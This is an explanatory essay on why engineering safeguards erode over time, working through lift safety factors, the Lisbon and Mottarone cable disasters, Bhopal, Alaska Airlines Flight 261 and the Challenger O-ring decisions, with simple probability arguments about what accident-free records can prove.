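# Why Safety Safeguards Erode as Engineered Systems Grow More Complex

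## What a safeguard is and what counts as losing one

Lifts, power stations, aircraft and banks all have protections against their own failure. Since the 1980s, researchers who study industrial accidents have argued that these protections tend to weaken over the years, usually because of a series of ordinary decisions about cost, schedule and competition. Some add that this becomes more likely, or harder to notice, as systems grow more complex. The argument began with chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and people now apply it to finance, robots and artificial intelligence.

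A safeguard is a device, rule, reserve or check whose purpose is to prevent an accident or limit its harm. An ordinary passenger lift has all four: the brake is a device, the rated load posted in the car is a rule, the spare strength of ropes much stronger than the load requires is a reserve, and the inspector's visit is a check. In case the brake fails, a lift usually also has a governor that detects a car moving too fast, "safeties" that then clamp the car to its guide rails, and buffers at the bottom of the shaft. The American code for older lifts, ASME's *Safety Code for Existing Elevators and Escalators* (2020), has a separate section for each.

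The safety margin is the distance between how a system normally runs and the point at which it fails. *Suspension and safety gear*, part of a code of practice for lifts, expresses this margin for lift ropes as a safety factor, which is the breaking load of the ropes divided by everything that hangs from them. The factor must be at least 8. If the car weighs 1,000 kilograms and may carry 600, the ropes must be able to hold 12,800 kilograms. If wear then takes away a quarter of their strength, the factor drops to 6, but the lift runs exactly as it did before and passengers cannot tell that anything has changed.

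Defence in depth means putting several safeguards in series, so that an accident requires all of them to fail. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen wrote in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, in the late 1980s, that this works only if the failures are causally independent. If three safeguards each fail on one occasion in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, all three fail together once in a million occasions. If a single cause can disable all three, the rate can be as high as one in a hundred. This is why *Suspension and safety gear* requires a traction lift to have at least two independent ropes.

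When one layer fails in a system with many, the system often shows no reaction, so the fault can go unnoticed. Rasmussen thought this a serious drawback of layers. The main concern is then how long the fault lasts. If a lift brake develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average and is inspected yearly, the fault lasts about six months before anyone finds it, and the lift spends 5% of its life without a working brake. Inspecting the same brake monthly reduces that to less than 0.5%.

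A system can also have fewer layers of protection than it appears to have. The Glória funicular in Lisbon ran two cars of about 14 tonnes each on a steep street, joined by an underground cable so that each balanced the other. On 3 September 2025 the cable gave way at its fastening under the upper car, and the crash killed 16 people. *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025), from Portugal's rail accident investigators, GPIAAF, describes the intended protection. If the cable lost tension, the air brakes in each car should engage, and a separate device at the top of the hill should cut the power, which also applies the brakes. The device worked, and the driver applied both the air brake and the hand brake, but the car still reached about 60 kilometres an hour because the brakes were too weak to stop it without the other car's weight on the cable. The cable, air brake and hand brake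 looked like three safeguards but amounted to one for this failure. The daily visual check could not help either, because nobody can see the fastening without taking it apart.

The trouble was at the cable's fastening. The cable itself had an ample margin on paper. GPIAAF put its breaking load at about 662 kilonewtons, while a full car of some 17 tonnes on the average slope of 18% pulls with roughly 30 kilonewtons, which gives a safety factor above 20. The cable had also been in service for only 337 of its permitted 600 days.

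### Four ways to lose protection

An organisation can remove a safeguard, weaken it, bypass it in daily use, or leave it alone while the system outgrows it.

Removal is the easiest loss to spot because somebody usually has to sign for it, but it can go unnoticed when the safeguard is a check rather than a piece of equipment. The Portugal Post's *Cable Failure Blamed as Initial Probe Details Lisbon Funicular Crash* reports that a 2020 legal change took cable systems from before 1986 out of the national transport authority's remit, on the assumption that private inspections every four years would be enough. GPIAAF's own note says more narrowly that the authority did not supervise the funicular, and that three days after the crash the investigators could not yet establish which public body should have.

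A weakened safeguard is still in place and keeps its old name. Lisbon's Glória funicular still had a cable, but the BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings* describes investigators' preliminary findings that the cable Carris, the line's operator, acquired in 2022 was not certified for carrying passengers and that nobody tested it before installation. Diário de Notícias' *Funiculares de Lisboa. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026) reports that auditors from CATIM, a Portuguese engineering centre, later found that the cable's certificates ruled out use with a swivel, and that the fastenings had swivels. It is unsettled whether any of this caused the cable to break. The same type of cable had run on the line for 601 days without incident, and the investigators were certain that other factors played a part. They now expect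 to publish their final report by the end of March 2027.

A bypassed safeguard is intact but disabled. On 23 May 2021 the haulage cable of the Mottarone cable car in northern Italy snapped, the emergency brake failed to engage, and 14 people died. According to an Italian police officer cited in Claims Journal's *3 Arrested in Italy Cable Car Crash; Clamp Deactivated Brake* (2021), the brake had kept engaging by itself and stopping the service, so some weeks earlier staff had put a fork-shaped clamp on it as a temporary fix. Prosecutors called the motive economic and wrote that the head of operations had admitted to blocking the brake repeatedly, as ANSA reported in *Cable car disaster suspects sacrificed safety for money* (2021). The case ended in three plea bargains and two dismissals, according to VareseNews' *A Verbania tre patteggiamenti e due proscioglimenti per la tragedia del Mottarone*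 (2025), so no trial tested the prosecutors' account of the motive. ANSA's *Mottarone cable old and frayed human errors says report* (2022) described the cable as old and frayed, which means the brake was disabled while the cable was wearing out.

A system can outgrow a safeguard without anyone making a decision about safety. If the owner of the lift whose ropes can hold 12,800 kilograms refits the car with a stone floor and mirrors that add 400 kilograms, the safety factor drops from 8 to 6.4, even though the ropes haven't changed. New York City tried to prevent this through its building code, where *Article 14. Elevators* (1938) counts a change in a lift's use, capacity or dead weight as an alteration that requires an application. Rules can also allow a safeguard to fall behind. In places that had adopted a lift code, the Missouri Code of State Regulations holds lifts to the version in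 force when they were installed, so an old lift can comply fully while the standard for new ones advances.

The Glória brakes may or may not count as a safeguard that the system outgrew. They do if they could once hold a car unaided and the cars later became too heavy for them. If they never could, the protection was missing from the start, so nothing eroded. GPIAAF's list of questions includes the original design and its later alterations.

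### Erosion and justified relaxation

Erosion is a loss of protection over time that is not justified by new evidence about the hazard. Removing a safeguard counts as erosion unless people have learned that the danger is smaller than they thought, or something else now provides equivalent protection.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) told its inspectors that safeguards should be relaxed only in exceptional cases. Its examples, in a since-withdrawn circular called *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, were a substance that turns out to be far less toxic than people believed and a significant fall in the number of people at risk.

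Cost helps determine which safeguards a company must have. Under British law, companies must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that this means weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. The withdrawn circular gave figures for this comparison. Inspectors divided a measure's cost per death prevented by a standard value of about £1 million. A company could decline the measure only if its cost was grossly disproportionate, which meant a ratio of at least 1 and possibly 2 for risks close to what HSE regarded as broadly acceptable, and at least 10 for risks at the edge of the intolerable. A measure costing £5 million per death prevented might therefore be optional at a fairly safe plant but compulsory at a dangerous one.

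That calculation determines whether a company must add a safeguard. A company that uses it to justify removing one has a fair case if it has learned something new about the risk, but a poor one if only the budget has changed. Two examples show that these cases are not always easy to tell apart.

Suppose a factory replaces the steel guard on a cutting machine with a light beam that stops the blade when a hand interrupts the beam. If the blade takes half a second to stop and a hand moves at 1.6 metres a second, the beam must be at least 80 centimetres from the blade. Then the machine's brake wears, and stopping takes 0.7 seconds. The beam should now be 1.12 metres away, but it is still at 80 centimetres. The steel guard didn't depend on the brake, and it also caught flying fragments, which a beam cannot do. But if workers had to unbolt the guard to clear every jam and often left it off, the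 beam may well protect them better in practice. The comparison therefore has to consider each hazard, how workers actually used the guard, and the upkeep of the beam. If the beam protects workers less well and is chosen for its price, the swap counts as erosion. HSE's circular ruled out accepting a less protected option because it was much cheaper.

The other example is a rule that a manager drops because it has never prevented anything in thirty years. Thirty years without an accident are compatible with a true rate of one accident every ten years, since at that rate a clear run of that length would still occur about one time in twenty. The rule was also in force throughout, so the record is no evidence of what would happen without it. Rasmussen observed that a separate safety programme that succeeds has no visible results, so it is the first to be cut when money is short.

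Better evidence would be a count of the times the rule stopped something, such as when an overloaded lift did not move or an inspector condemned a worn rope, together with the record of similar sites that never had the rule. If inspectors everywhere have found nothing, and engineers can explain why the defect no longer occurs, dropping the inspection is reasonable. But people can easily resent a safeguard because it never acts and looks useless, or because it acts too often and looks like a nuisance, as the Mottarone brake did.

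### Complexity, coupling and the claims to test

Two more terms come from *Normal Accidents*, in which the American sociologist Charles Perrow used them to build a theory that some accidents are inevitable. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. A lift on its own is fairly simple, but if it is connected to the fire alarm, the door locks and the building's computer network, a change to the locks may trap people on the floor to which the alarm has just sent the lift. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* requires designers to consider the installation as a whole because joining separate systems may add risk, though it may also create ways to reduce it.

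Tight coupling means a lack of slack between parts, so that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A system can be complex without being tightly coupled. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the American health research agency, describes many health care organisations as complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals as tightly coupled. The Glória was close to the reverse, tightly coupled but simple. It had two cars and one cable, and less than 50 seconds passed between the start of the trip and the final impact.

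The thesis that safeguards erode as systems grow more complex bundles three claims, and each could be false while the others hold:

- Commercial pressure weakens safeguards.
- Complexity makes this weakening more likely, or harder to see.
- The same will happen with robots and AI.

Mottarone fits the claim about commercial pressure, if the prosecutors were right about the motive. It is not evidence for the claim about complexity, because the bypass was a very simple one, a clamp on a brake, and the man who fitted it knew what it did.

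These claims are hard to test because investigators study accidents far more closely than they study organisations that had none. Rasmussen drew his picture of "gradual erosion" from analyses of accidents, and he warned that violations which look unacceptable afterwards can have been reasonable, even necessary, to the people doing the work. Suppose 18 of 20 companies with a serious accident had let some check lapse. If 1,800 of 2,000 accident-free companies had also let it lapse, the rate is the same in both groups and the lapse has no connection with accidents. If only 200 had, the connection is very strong. Accident reports hardly ever include the figure for accident-free companies.

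After the Lisbon crash, CATIM auditors examined the city's other historic lines. Diário de Notícias reported that the Lavra and Bica funiculars and the Santa Justa lift also had cables that met the wrong standard, though none of the three had crashed. The auditors judged the Lavra unfit to run and wanted urgent work on the Bica. They found Santa Justa's cable connections safe in all operating conditions despite the wrong standard, because the lift hangs on 12 cables.

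## Gradual drift under pressure to cut costs

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives a well-known explanation of why ordinary decisions weaken safeguards. It describes everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if it crosses the first, and the workload is more than staff will accept if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it can lead to an accident.

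Two pressures, which Rasmussen called gradients, act on the people working inside these boundaries. Managers want efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure. Staff look for ways to do the job with less effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push everyday practice toward the third boundary, the limit of safe operation. This gradual movement is called drift, and each step in it looks reasonable.

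The steps come from chance. Conditions change from day to day and people adjust their methods to suit, which Rasmussen compared to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. These adjustments have no overall direction, but people tend to keep the ones that save time or money. Suppose a routine inspection takes an hour, give or take a few minutes. Each time one runs 5% shorter than usual and causes no trouble, the crew treats that length as the new normal. After ten such changes, the inspection takes about 36 minutes, a 40% cut that nobody decided to make.

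Safety campaigns counteract this pressure, but he thought they worked only as long as someone kept them up. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it.

### Why layers wear away unnoticed

Defence in depth should help, but it also hides drift, because a breach of one layer often goes unnoticed. Rasmussen pointed out that whether a breach is dangerous depends on the other layers, which other people look after. He concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

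If four independent safeguards each fail on one in 100 demands (occasions when they have to act), all four will fail together on one demand in 100 million. If two departments each neglect a different safeguard until it fails half the time, the chance that all four fail rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 40,000, which is 2,500 times higher. Yet 1,000 demands in a row will pass without an accident about 97.5% of the time. A manager who judges safety by the accident record will therefore probably see nothing wrong, even though testing either neglected safeguard ten times would almost certainly reveal a failure.

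The same example shows why people cannot work out their own safe limit. The first department's neglect adds about one accident per two million demands. The same neglect by the second department adds about one per 41,000, roughly 50 times as many, because the first safeguard has already weakened.

These figures are too optimistic, because real safeguards share staff, budgets and power supplies. Suppose a power cut disables all four safeguards on one demand in 10,000. The well-kept system then has an accident about once in 10,000 demands instead of once in 100 million. The neglected one has an accident about once in 8,000, and its chance of getting through 1,000 demands without an accident drops from 97.5% to about 88%. Power cuts now add more risk than the neglect does. Neglect can also make safeguards fail together, for example when one understaffed night shift looks after both weak ones.

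### Bhopal, 1984

Rasmussen cited court reports on several disasters, including Bhopal in central India, as evidence that cost pressure had moved whole organisations toward an accident. The Bhopal plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. It made a pesticide from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water.

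On the night of 2–3 December 1984, between half a tonne and a tonne of water got into a tank holding about 41 tonnes of MIC. The tank heated up, its safety valve opened, and toxic gas spread over the city. Estimates of the deaths vary widely. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014) gives the state government's figure as 3,787, while Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024) cites an Indian government figure of 15,248.

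The company and the Indian government disagreed about who was to blame, but their investigations reached largely the same findings about the state of the safeguards. Most of the dates below come from Union Carbide's March 1985 report, which *Bhopal* (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 1985) summarised. Some of the reasons come from *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) and *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (National Academies, 2012).

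| Safeguard | Purpose | Out of action since | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C so that any reaction starts slowly | June 1984 | To save money, according to Macleod |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | June 1984 | It rang constantly once refrigeration stopped, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development |
| Nitrogen pressure in the tank | Keep contaminants out | About 21 October | A vent valve probably leaked, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin |
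| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | 23 October, on standby | MIC production had stopped |
| Flare | Burn any gas that was left | Unknown, possibly a few days before | Maintenance on corroded pipework, according to the National Academies |

The Bhopal pesticide plant was under heavy financial pressure. Making the pesticide there cost four times as much as in the United States, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Bhopal root cause analysis*. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development puts the losses at $4 million a year and says a 1983 cost-cutting programme brought layoffs, less maintenance and fewer inspections. By late 1984, the company planned to close the plant permanently at the end of December.

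The refrigeration at Bhopal is the clearest case of erosion. Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, kept its MIC at or below 5°C, while the MIC in Bhopal stood at 15 to 20°C for months. Jayaprakash's *The Crime of Union Carbide 03* quotes the company's report, which accepted that colder MIC would have reacted more slowly and given staff considerably more time. Switching off the refrigeration to save money also made the temperature alarm useless.

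Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace a longer chain that began when the plant was built. To save money, the Indian company made the tanks' vent pipes from carbon steel, which rusts, instead of stainless steel. This was defensible as long as a constant flow of nitrogen kept moist air out of the pipes. When the pumps for moving MIC proved unreliable, staff began pushing the liquid out with nitrogen pressure instead. To build pressure they had to close the vent, which stopped the flow that protected the pipes. The pipes rusted, and rust turns MIC vapour into a solid that clogs valves, so workers began washing the pipes with water, which must never get into an MIC tank. Each step solved a problem but also undid something an earlier step had relied on.

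Other parts of the record fit the model less well. The losses in the table all happened within six months at a plant that was about to close, which looks more like a rundown than a slow drift. People also knew about some of them. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development reports that managers had planned the refrigeration shutdown as early as January 1982, and that auditors from the parent company did not oppose it that May. The auditors did warn that equipment failure could release toxic material from the storage area. A local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, repeatedly warned of the danger, and Macleod writes that the company fired the union leaders who raised safety concerns.

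Accounts also differ on how much protection the plant ever had. The 1985 summary in Loss Prevention Bulletin blamed the "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures". The Indian government's scientists put much of the blame on the design, including the needless storage of MIC in very large tanks. Both sides had a stake in the answer, since the American parent had supplied the technology and the government was seeking compensation from it. Both accounts seem partly right. From the start, the scrubber was too small for such a release and the emergency water spray could not reach the top of the stack. But the refrigeration and the alarm were real protections that the plant later gave up.

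### The sabotage account

Union Carbide later blamed the water on sabotage, but its chairman, Warren Anderson, was more cautious when the company presented its early findings. "I can't impute malice here at all," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. In a later statement, the company said that only sabotage could have caused the leak, because the plant's safety systems would have kept water from getting in by accident. *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (Kalelkar, 1988), the main statement of this theory, concluded that someone had connected a water hose directly to the tank.

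The evidence of sabotage included a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and altered log sheets. Macleod calls it circumstantial and notes that everyone on shift contests it. History Today's *Clearing the Fog* points out that the company said it knew who the saboteur was but never took the person to court. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* adds that Kalelkar, whom the company's side presented as an independent consultant, had been on the company's investigating team.

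The Indian government's explanation, that water from washing a filter had flowed back through the pipes to the tank, has problems too. The filter was more than 100 metres away, and the water would have had to climb about seven metres and get past closed valves. When investigators drilled into the connecting pipe two months later, they found no water.

Bloch has since proposed that workers were trying to wash the clogged vent valve directly above the tank. This would explain the hose without assuming sabotage and requires only one more valve to have leaked. Loss Prevention Bulletin finds the idea convincing but accepts that the water's exact route may never be known.

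Sabotage would change who was to blame for the water, but the tank would still have been warm, the alarm silent and the scrubber idle. The case does raise a doubt about a stronger claim of Rasmussen's, that if one trigger for such an accident is avoided, another will set it off later. The Bhopal plant had less than a month left to run. If no water had got in that night, workers might well have used up the MIC and closed the plant, and few people outside the city would have heard of its missing safeguards.

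### Many small decisions

Rasmussen also analysed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after leaving with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. His diagram of the causes shows a shipyard adding heavy equipment, haulage firms sending overloaded lorries and passenger managers letting too many people aboard, all of which made the ship less stable. It also shows operations managers transferring the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and pressing the crew for time. Each department was trying to be cost-effective, and none could see in its daily work how its choices combined with everyone else's. The diagram connects these decisions but does not show how much money each one saved or how much risk it added.

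The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed the idea under the name "drift into failure". Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, applies it to Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in January 2000. A large screw and nut in the tail controlled the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, and the nut's thread had worn out. Grease was supposed to slow the wear, and a regular "end-play check" measured how loose the nut had become. Over the years, the time between both kinds of maintenance grew:

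| | Hours between greasings | Hours between end-play checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | |
| 1994 | 1,600 | |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

After 1985, no single change lengthened the greasing interval by more than about 60%, but the total increase was more than sevenfold. The check mattered more as mechanics greased the screw less often, but the interval between checks was growing too. This was partly because the airline tied both tasks to its general maintenance visits, so when it spaced out the visits, the greasing and the checks also became less frequent.

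Dekker argues that people at the airline kept lengthening the interval because they could measure the savings in time and money immediately, while the loss of safety was hard to measure at all. Each uneventful year then seemed to confirm that the last change was safe, and that change became the starting point for the next. He draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who called the gradual acceptance of departures from earlier standards the normalization of deviance. This acceptance also means that reporting systems can miss the problem. Skipping a check at 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident before 1985, but by 1996 the approved schedule allowed it.

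The schedule does not fully explain the crash, though. The screw from the wreckage showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled service, and it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Someone probably skipped the job or did it badly. According to Dekker, mechanics often greased the screw at night, reaching through access panels that were barely big enough for one hand. A shorter interval would at least have given them more chances to do it properly.

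### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulated Rasmussen's model on a computer using system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities affect one another over time. Under pressure to improve performance, the simulated organisation behaved much as he had described and ended up dangerously close to the limit. This shows that the forces he named can produce the behaviour he described. It cannot show that real companies behave this way, because the modellers built those forces into the simulation. Other modellers have included forces that may counteract this drift. In the simulation by Lyneis and Madnick (2008), for example, an organisation can learn from its mistakes.

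A more serious objection is that people recognise drift only in hindsight and could find it in the events leading up to any accident. Rasmussen made a similar point about human error. He wrote that people never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike simply by working to rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore always find someone who broke a rule. They can also find cost cuts and changed procedures, but these prove little unless accident-free companies had fewer of them.

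The model is also hard to refute, because a defender can attribute riskier practices at a company to cost pressure and unchanged practices to safety campaigns that balanced the pressure. *Going Solid*, a paper on patient safety that uses the model, also allows for stable operation and calls the model "descriptive rather than normative". To make a real prediction, someone would have to measure the pressures before saying which way practice will move. Dekker's version is even harder to test. If, as he argues, accidents in very safe industries grow out of normal work without any incidents beforehand, an observer would struggle to tell a drifting airline from a sound one.

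People can often see drift while it is happening but do not know how far away the limit is. Anyone at Alaska Airlines could have graphed the greasing intervals in 1996. The end-play check also measured wear in thousandths of an inch, which showed how much margin remained. In 1997 the accident aircraft measured exactly 0.040 inches, the maximum allowed. After a second, more favourable reading, the airline put it back into service without replacing any parts. Nobody required technicians to record these measurements, so nobody could see a trend in the wear.

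Even a good graph would not show whether the change was dangerous, since airlines have safely lengthened many maintenance intervals. To test the theory fairly, researchers would need to choose a group of companies before anyone knew which would have accidents, then track the cost pressure on each and the condition of its safeguards. The results would count against the theory if safeguards did not weaken more at companies under greater pressure, or if companies whose safeguards weakened did not have more accidents.

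*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a way to watch for drift in software systems before they fail, and describes two obstacles. First, many useful measurements are shares of a whole, so when one goes up, another must come down. A team that hires more people to write new features will spend a smaller share of its time on testing, even if it tests for as many hours as before. A monitoring tool can flag this harmless shift as growing risk. Second, companies keep rebuilding their software, so a model of how the system normally behaves may be out of date before the rare failure it should predict.

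## How warning signs come to be accepted as normal

At Alaska Airlines, mechanics drifted into greasing the same screw less and less often. An organisation can also lose protection while its procedures stay the same, because its members change their minds about what a warning means. Vaughan developed her idea of the normalization of deviance from a case of this kind, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986, which killed all seven people on board. *Changing NASA* (Vaughan, 2006) describes engineers and managers who found damage that the shuttle's design did not allow, examined it, judged it acceptable, flew again, and then used that judgement as the starting point for the next one.

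Accepting warning signs as normal is different from deliberately breaking rules, as the man who knowingly disabled the brake at Mottarone by clamping it did. The people Vaughan studied believed they were following the rules. They held the required meetings and wrote down their reasons, so an auditor looking for violations might have found few.

### Burned seals on the shuttle's boosters

Two solid-fuel rocket boosters helped lift the space shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep the burning gas in. The secondary ring was meant to seal the joint if the primary ring failed. A layer of putty shielded both rings from the heat. The Rogers Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

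Some engineers worried about the joint before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test, pressure bent it open, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. The opening could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two memos making the same case, and the Commission found no reply to either.

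In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the motor passed 40% of its maximum pressure, and they reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. Shuttle rules required one, so NASA approved a waiver the following March, about a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the secondary ring would work in nearly all cases.

By then, the rings had already begun to burn in flight. These are the main steps in the Commission's history of the damage:

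| Flight | Damage | Grounds for flying again |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches burned from a primary ring | None; the next flight's review did not discuss it |
| February 1984 | Burns on two primary rings | A calculated maximum burn of 0.090 inches, and a laboratory ring that still sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Gas past primary rings, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Short exposure to the gas, and the secondary ring as a backup |
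| April 1985 | 0.171 inches burned from a primary ring near the nozzle, which never sealed, and 0.032 inches from the secondary ring | An inadequate leak test, which NASA made stricter |

The case for flying was at least arguable in 1984. The laboratory test was new evidence about the hazard, even if it left a margin of only 0.005 inches over the worst burn Thiokol thought possible. The case became much weaker in 1985. The January argument relied on a backup that NASA had ruled out in its paperwork two years earlier, and the burn in April was more than twice the predicted maximum, which Thiokol had by then lowered to 0.070 inches.

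Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, that if the calculation had failed at the nozzle, it was suspect for the other joints too. Mulloy replied that the calculated maximum applied only to rings that sealed, and that the nozzle ring never had. But the engineers needed to know whether a ring would seal, and the calculation assumed that it would.

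The leak test itself contributed to the damage. To check a joint, technicians pumped air into the space between its two rings. At low pressure the putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure made holes in the putty, and during launch hot gas shot through them at the rings. The share of flights with damage at the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and to 88% after the second. Engineers at both organisations knew about this side effect but accepted it because a ring that had passed the stricter test could at least form a seal.

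Vaughan argues that the damage was hard to interpret because of its pattern. Some signals were mixed, as when two flights without ring damage followed the burns of August 1984. Others were weak because they seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, linked the damage of January 1985 to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the signals became routine. Eight of the nine flights in 1985 returned with burns, soot or signs of heat on a ring, so engineers expected to see such marks.

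After the damage of April 1985, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal block that should have stayed in place until someone solved the problem or showed that it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Commission that before each flight he had asked whether the latest damage was within "our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. Each flight that survived a new kind of damage expanded that base, so later flights could pass the test with worse damage.

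Some people at Thiokol never accepted the seal problem as normal. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could cost lives. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team working on the seals was constantly being delayed. In December another engineer, Brian Russell, recommended closing the problem in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

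### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had got past them than ever before. Thiokol's tests suggested why. When engineers moved a metal surface away from a squeezed ring at 100°F, the rubber kept contact with it. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, a ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

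On the evening of 27 January, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the call from their testimony. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing criteria, and that Thiokol was proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch. He said that such a limit might force NASA to wait until April.

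Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the company rejoined the call, it recommended launching.

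Normally a contractor had to show that its booster was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the change until days later. The change mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Such evidence is enough to delay a launch if managers must prove safety, but not if engineers must prove danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that cold joints would fail, because five of *Challenger*'s joints held.

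Better use of the existing data would have helped the participants. They looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F in no obvious pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. These figures cover only the joints between segments, like the one that failed on *Challenger*.

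Engineers could inspect the boosters from 23 flights; those from one other flight sank. Seven of the 23 flights had damage, including the four coldest. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four would be among the seven is roughly 1 in 250.

The stricter leak test complicates the comparison, because NASA used it on these joints before all four cold flights but not before the earliest warm ones. Among the 15 flights that had the test, damage appeared on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones about once in 91 times. Both results somewhat overstate the evidence against cold, because the dividing line between cold and warm comes from the same data. But cold still looks like a serious risk, and *Challenger* launched with its rings at about 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees Fahrenheit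 colder than on any earlier flight.

The officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' objections. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the countdown if he had known. NASA's safety staff could not tell him because, as the Presidential Commission noted, nobody had thought to invite them to the call where the engineers objected.

### What 24 safe flights could show

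Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights has the same weakness as a manager's appeal to thirty years without an accident. If each flight had an independent 11.7% chance of ending in disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights would be 0.883 to the 24th power, or about 5%. So 24 successes can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk higher than about 11.7% per flight, and the true risk could still be more than one loss in every nine flights.

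The record was even weaker for a cold launch. Only four flights had launched with the rings at 63°F or below, and none had launched near 31°F. By the same method, four successes are compatible with a risk of up to about 53%.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. He noted that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

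The 24 flights could hardly settle this disagreement, since a clean record had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were. A loss within 25 flights is much more informative, because it had about a 22% chance on the engineers' figure but only about a 1 in 4,000 chance on the managers'. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68.

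Before the Challenger accident, NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. Managers replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

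Feynman also objected to officials treating the damage as evidence of a safety margin. Before the last flight, they had noted that the burns of January 1985 went only a third as deep as a cut that would make a ring fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge that cracks under its expected load. If the crack goes a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor of three, because the design did not allow for any crack. The rings were not supposed to burn either. Thiokol's formula for predicting burns did not support the officials' argument, since it came from fitting a curve to scattered data, and some measurements were twice as high as the curve.

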